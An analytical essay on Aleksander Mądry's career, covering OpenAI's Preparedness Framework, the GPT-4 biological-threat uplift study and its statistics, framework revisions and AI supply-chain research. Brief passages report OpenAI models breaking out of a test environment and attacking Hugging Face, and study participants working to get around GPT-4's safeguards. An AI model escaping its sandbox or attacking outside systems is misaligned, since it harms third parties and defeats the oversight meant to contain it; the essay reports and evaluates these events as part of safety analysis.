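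At Mądry's December talk, a listener objected that a group of only OpenAI employees would be biased, because people who choose to work there tend to think alike. Mądry replied that the group existed to guide internal decisions, that outside views would reach it in other ways, and that OpenAI was helping to build a community of independent testers and auditors. This answers only part of the objection, because outsiders could inform a decision but could not stop a release. The advisory group could not stop one either. Only the board could overrule the chief executive, and the events of November had shown how difficult that was.

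The levels were also vague. OpenAI called them speculative and promised to refine them as evidence came in. The sample tests in the document have an X in place of each pass mark, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same results made a model High. The rules depended heavily on how good the team's tests were.

### Did GPT-4 help people plan biological threats?

In January 2024, the team published one of its first big tests, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which Mądry co-wrote. The study tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did. The researchers recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4.

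Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The tasks concerned unrelated organisms and processes, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Their completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. GPT-4 did not make people faster or their answers more original. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

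The last statement depends on how many comparisons the researchers counted. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With many comparisons, some will pass that test by luck, so statisticians often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.5%. The researchers compared every measure for every task in each group, and no difference passed the corrected test. In a footnote they acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy, tested alone, would have been significant.

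Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that this single test was the right one because the correction is meant for researchers who test many ideas and report whichever one works, while this study had an obvious main question from the start. He also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it.

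Marcus is right about the correction. OpenAI had written that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm, and a stricter test makes misses more likely. The coin-toss argument is less convincing, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the stronger experts were in the GPT-4 half by chance, all five results would favor GPT-4. The figures suggest that GPT-4 gave the experts some help, but with 25 people in each half, they leave the amount very uncertain and don't justify the words "at most".

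The study also can't show whether experts or students benefit more from GPT-4. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, which refused in roughly 10% of their conversations, and they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than the researchers had intended.

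The study was also limited because participants in both groups worked alone and could not use GPT-4 with browsing or data analysis tools. Finding information is only part of creating a weapon, and Walsh (2024) noted that even "mild uplift" may overstate the danger, since the researchers tested access to information and not the ability to make anything. The researchers found that much of the information was already easy to find online, and suggested that laboratory access and practical skill were more likely to hold attackers back. They also did not know how large an improvement would be dangerous, which they needed to know to tell Medium from High under the framework.

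### The move to reasoning research

In July 2024 Mądry lost the Preparedness job after about nine months. In *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Kaur and Biswas quoted Altman as saying that Mądry was working on a "very important research project". Altman said two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over Preparedness as part of "unifying our safety work". A spokesperson said Mądry would have a bigger role in research.

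The Information, which broke the story, described the move as a removal. A person who had seen the internal announcement told its reporter that the new job, on fundamental work in reasoning, seemed much less prominent than the old one. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC report, also cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had removed him less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the change was particularly alarming and that Mądry had at one point been the only person there in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

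Both accounts may be true. Altman's description of the project holds up fairly well, since reasoning soon became central to OpenAI's products. In September 2024 the company released o1-preview, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But a researcher can work on an important project without having any authority over safety decisions, and Mądry no longer ran the tests on which those decisions depended. Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of the new role. OpenAI has not said publicly why it changed leaders when it did, and the senators' letter came after the decision, so the timing proves little.

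Mądry is listed as an author on OpenAI research from the following months. *SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) is a set of 500 real software problems that programmers checked because many in the original set were unclear or had unfair tests. *MLE-bench* (October 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past machine learning competitions and compares their results with those of human entrants. The best system, built on o1-preview, reached at least bronze-medal level in 16.9% of them. Both measure skills relevant to the framework's autonomy category. Mądry also co-wrote work on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and continued to publish with the MIT group on data attribution.

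### What became of the framework

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and Candela gave up the Preparedness job the following spring. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of all governance.

OpenAI published a second version of the framework on April 15, 2025. It kept three main categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved persuasion, the danger that most contest entrants had stressed, to its general rules on product use. The company also dropped the Low and Medium levels and stopped giving models a separate score after safeguards. It now asks whether a model has reached High or Critical and, if so, whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

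Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and a co-author of the GPT-4 study, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that were further trained for dangerous tasks. This is a real loss because a weak attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities makes a model look safer than it is, just as a one-step attack does with an image classifier. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that the criticism was not very fair.

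The revision also allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* noted. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, the clause lets the least careful developer influence OpenAI's safety requirements.

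The biological rating rose soon afterward. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected some successors to the company's o3 reasoning model to reach High. OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses websites and runs code for its user. As NTI's *Risky Business* explains, the rating meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI had no definitive proof that it could, and applied the rating as a precaution. An uncertain result had counted as reassurance in the GPT-4 study, but by mid-2025 OpenAI was treating uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards, which suits an early warning system better.

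In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic to run Preparedness. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged its safety and research groups in July. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month, and Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

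The timing looked bad because, weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

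Much of this dispute is about the word "disbanded", since both sides agree that different senior staff are responsible for different risks. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025. Dividing responsibility this way can put testing closer to the people who build the models, but makes it less clear who is responsible for the overall judgment. The 2023 rules required one team to report on every category each month.

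In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the framework's Critical level. The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The slowdown is good evidence that the framework could still hold back a model after the reported breakup, though the public can't tell whether a separate team would have acted sooner.

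In May 2026, Mądry announced that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic effects of AI. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report in The Verge, gives "last summer" as the date of his move to reasoning research, but he moved a year earlier.

He was away for about five months. In October 2026 he returned to OpenAI to work on safety alongside Pachocki, by then the chief scientist, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (Duran San Juan, 2026) links the return to Mądry's warning that AI had entered a new level of risk, when OpenAI was dealing with a series of security incidents involving its models.

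## Mądry's arguments about AI policy and risk

Before joining OpenAI, Mądry directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. A "deployable" system here is one reliable enough for real use, which means it keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data and when some users want it to fail. How reliable it must be depends on what people use it for and who answers for its mistakes, which are partly questions for governments. Mądry worked on these questions as a co-leader of the MIT AI Policy Forum, alongside Luis Videgaray of MIT's business school, a former finance and foreign minister of Mexico.

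### The testimony of March 2023

On March 8, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Mądry testified before a House subcommittee at a hearing called "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he first argued that AI would spread through the whole economy. He said that anyone could now give a model instructions in plain English, and that scale had made the simple principle of predicting the next word remarkably powerful. ChatGPT's training text was at least 160 times the size of Wikipedia.

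Second, he argued that the risks were real but manageable. Several came from his research. When asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, probably because a well-known riddle with equal weights appears many times in its training data. Users could also manipulate chatbots into making threats. He also listed biased data, fraud and fake media, and wrote that monitoring and reducing such risks, for example through audits, should have the highest priority.

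Third, he warned against treating these systems as human. Some laws require a decision-maker to explain a decision to the person affected, and a human official can do so by giving reasons. A chatbot will also produce fluent reasons on request, but even experts could not tell why it had given a particular answer, so its explanation is little evidence of how it reached that answer. Mądry asked for a new technical and legal framework for decisions made by AI, and for policies that help people check what the models tell them.

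His fourth point was about the AI supply chain, the organizations whose models, data and services are combined in one AI product. He expected that very few companies could afford to build the large base models and that many would build products on them.

Mądry delivered his best-known line in reply to Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, rather than in his written statement. Connolly asked why AI should go any better than social media, which Congress had been reluctant to regulate. According to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Advances in AI*, 2023), Mądry replied that government "cannot abdicate AI to the big tech" because those companies have other priorities. He called regulation a very important tool but thought rushed rules might be premature and still too slow. He said government should begin by asking companies what they are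 building and why, what their algorithms are meant to achieve, how anyone will know whether they achieve it, and how the public can influence those aims.

Another witness, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urged Congress to legislate now. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted government to support the innovators and "work on the edges" where people misuse the technology. Mądry's position was somewhere between theirs. When Connolly said he doubted Washington would regulate quickly, Mądry answered that this was exactly what worried him.

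Asking questions is a sensible start, since legislators can hardly write a good testing requirement without knowing how companies test their models, but it doesn't require companies to change anything. Legislators would also learn very little from a base model's training objective, which is to predict the next word. Knowing that doesn't help anyone work out how a product built on the model will treat job applicants.

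Seven months after this warning, Mądry joined OpenAI. The move doesn't contradict what he told Congress, which was about the duties of government, and someone inside a company can investigate his questions with far better access than a committee has. OpenAI answered some of them publicly in its Preparedness Framework. But the company wrote and applied the framework's rules itself, so a country that relies on them is doing more or less what he warned against.

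### From a base model to a hiring decision

That spring Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2023) published a series of essays on AI supply chains in *Thoughts on AI Policy*, a blog for which Mądry also wrote. Mądry co-wrote the third essay, on who would provide AI to the world. The next essay, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), summarized the third essay's conclusion that nobody could yet rule out a monopoly or oligopoly among the companies that make base models.

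Two years later, *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), which Mądry co-authored, put the argument in mathematical form. It represents a supply chain as a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset, with arrows to whatever is built from it. Unlike ordinary components, which keep their properties when combined, AI components blend together, so it is hard to tell from the finished model which component caused what.

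In his testimony, Mądry gave the example of a hiring tool. Suppose an error in data collection biases a base model against graduates of one high school. A second company fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on specialized data) to summarize résumés, and the summaries understate these graduates' achievements. A third company builds a tool that scores the summaries, and an employer uses the scores to choose whom to interview.

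Suppose also that 20% of applicants normally get an interview and that the fault cuts this to 10% for the affected graduates. An employer with ten such applicants will interview about one of them instead of two, and nobody would notice. The company that sells the hiring tool may have 1,000 such applicants across all its customers. It would find about 100 interviews instead of the expected 200, a gap far too large to be chance, but only if it records applicants' schools and thinks to check.

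| Organization | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model developer | The base model and its training data, but rarely who gets hired | The source of the fault, at the risk of disturbing other products |
| Résumé summarizer | Its own model and fine-tuning data | Its fine-tuning, which may not fully remove the fault |
| Hiring tool seller | Scores, and perhaps outcomes, for many employers | How it scores, or which supplier it uses |
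| Employer | Its own few applicants | Whether to use the tool |

Changing suppliers may not help if the rival tool is built on the same base model. A rejected graduate can likewise apply elsewhere and encounter the same fault. Hopkins and colleagues call the general problem dispersed control, where downstream adjustments may be unable to reverse a change made upstream. They also describe hidden interactions. If the summarizer's fine-tuning data overlap with the base model's training data, the summarizer may be overconfident on those cases, and a company that doesn't know about the overlap has no reason to look for the problem.

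Liability is harder still, and Mądry left open whether it should fall on the employer, the seller of the tool, whoever assembled the data or the developer of the base model. US discrimination law partly settles this, because an employer is normally responsible for its own hiring practices even if another company wrote the software. The applicant therefore has someone to sue, but the burden falls on the organization least able to find or fix the fault. Mądry's worst case was a system that fails even though every company in the chain has met its duty of care.

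Suppose the law also entitles the rejected applicant to an explanation. One common method, LIME, changes the input slightly many times, records how the output moves, and fits a linear function that shows which facts about the applicant mattered most. The hiring company can do this for its own model, but for the models it buys it may depend on explanations from their makers. It multiplies these together by the chain rule of calculus, and the errors multiply as well. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues proved that

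final error ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ × (first model's error) + K × (1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

The errors here are average squared errors. C and K depend on how strongly the models react to changes in their inputs and on how noisy each explanation is. With four models and C = 2, the first error grows eightfold and the later models add 7K. The growth is exponential only if C is above 1. If the models damp changes strongly enough, early errors shrink along the chain.

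In simulations, too, as chains got longer or more models fed into each step, the assembled explanation agreed less with one computed on the whole system at once. An applicant who followed the assembled advice would consistently have to change more about themselves to get a different answer. The simulations used small networks trained on artificial data, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it misleads real applicants. A company could get around the problem by running the whole chain hundreds or thousands of times for a single decision. Hopkins and colleagues assumed that companies would avoid the cost. Companies surely wouldn't do this for every applicant, but a court could reasonably demand it in a disputed case.

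In 2023 Mądry told Congress that AI was "not particularly well suited for deployment through complex supply chains". The 2025 paper is milder and describes the growth of these chains as a healthy sign of specialization. Both can be right, since dividing the work makes AI products cheaper but harder to control.

### Should the rules fall on the largest developers?

A government could avoid most of this complexity by regulating mainly the few companies that build the largest models. They are easy to find because training such a model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few firms make. Correcting a fault in the base model can help every product built on it. Some dangers, such as useful advice on biological weapons, are present in the base model whatever anyone builds with it, and a small company that sells résumé software would lack both the ability and the money to test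 for them. Mądry's own premises support much of this case, since he predicted that few companies would build the largest models and that the number of startups building on them would grow rapidly.

His group's second case study counts against relying only on rules for base models. Hopkins and colleagues considered a base model trained to meet a fairness condition, for instance that its scores reveal nothing about an applicant's sex. A company that fine-tunes the model can undo this, though doing so has other drawbacks. Whether the base model meets the condition also changes how much accuracy the company must give up for fairness, even if the company defines fairness differently. So a fairness rule for base models would not guarantee a fair hiring tool, and it could make the toolmaker's own legal duties harder to meet. Leaving fairness out of the base model also affects the tools built on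 it.

The two kinds of harm call for different rules. If any user could get dangerous results from the base model, the rules should target its developer. Hiring discrimination also depends on what other companies add and how an employer uses the resulting tool, so the tool's seller should have to test outcomes across all its customers. Sellers would then need information from the companies upstream, such as known weaknesses and advance notice of updates. In 2023, Mądry raised a similar requirement only as a question, asking whether each company should have to communicate its design process.

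In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, which Mądry did not co-author, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organizations. No regulator could examine them all closely, which favors starting at the top of the supply chain. Cen and colleagues also argue that control over resources is concentrated there, while use and risk spread quickly below. Their data can't establish how concentrated the industry is, however, because the search started from 36 major model developers and best covers the organizations around them. Public documents also leave out private deals.

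### Caution in 2026

Mądry gave several interviews to Polish media in November 2026, just after returning to OpenAI. The headline of Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI* (2026) quotes him calling this "a time for far-reaching caution". A week later, WP Wiadomości's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) ran under the words "the jokes are over".

The more alarming phrase "nobody is prepared" comes from an essay on the pace of AI by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is easy to credit to the wrong person because Money.pl's *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (2026) puts it in a headline next to the news that a Pole has returned to OpenAI with a warning. Pachocki had been saying similar things since at least September. Rzeczpospolita's *Polak z OpenAI bije na alarm* (2026) reported that he warned then that laboratories were losing control over their models' "thought processes" and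 called for slower development.

The Money.pl interview also covered Europe and the investment boom. On the risk of a bubble, Money.pl's *Ktoś straci pieniądze* (2026) quotes Mądry as saying that "someone will lose money". It puts OpenAI's value at $1.3 trillion, Anthropic's at nearly $1 trillion and investment in AI at 3.6% of US GDP. Others besides investors would also be exposed. In 2023 Mądry asked what would happen downstream if a base model suddenly went offline, which could happen if its developer ran out of money. Cen and colleagues raise a related concern about circular financing, in which companies invest in one another and so inflate their apparent value.

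He sounded calmer at the 2023 hearing. When Nancy Mace, who chaired it, asked whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was science fiction, Mądry said he was "not too worried" about a Terminator-style scenario. He feared the more mundane but very corrosive effects of AI built to maximize profit and adoption, as social media was, and of children trusting ChatGPT and never learning to reason. But later in the hearing he said he was really worried about countries preparing for wars fought within a millisecond, because nobody knew how to make such systems safe.

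By December 2023, when he gave a talk on Preparedness, Mądry was warning against dismissing risks as "not real yet". The technology had advanced, with GPT-4 released six days after the hearing, but his new job probably explains more of this shift, since he now had to justify looking for catastrophic risks before there was proof.

Changes in the technology explain Mądry's urgency in 2026 better than his job does. His written testimony listed among ChatGPT's failures its insistence that no country's name starts with V. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and one had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Someone with the same standards of evidence would be more worried after that. His job still matters, because a person hired to work on safety has better information about the dangers and a professional reason to stress them. It is less clear that he has changed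 his mind about which danger is worst, because a call for caution is equally consistent with fearing criminals with powerful tools or AI that nobody controls.
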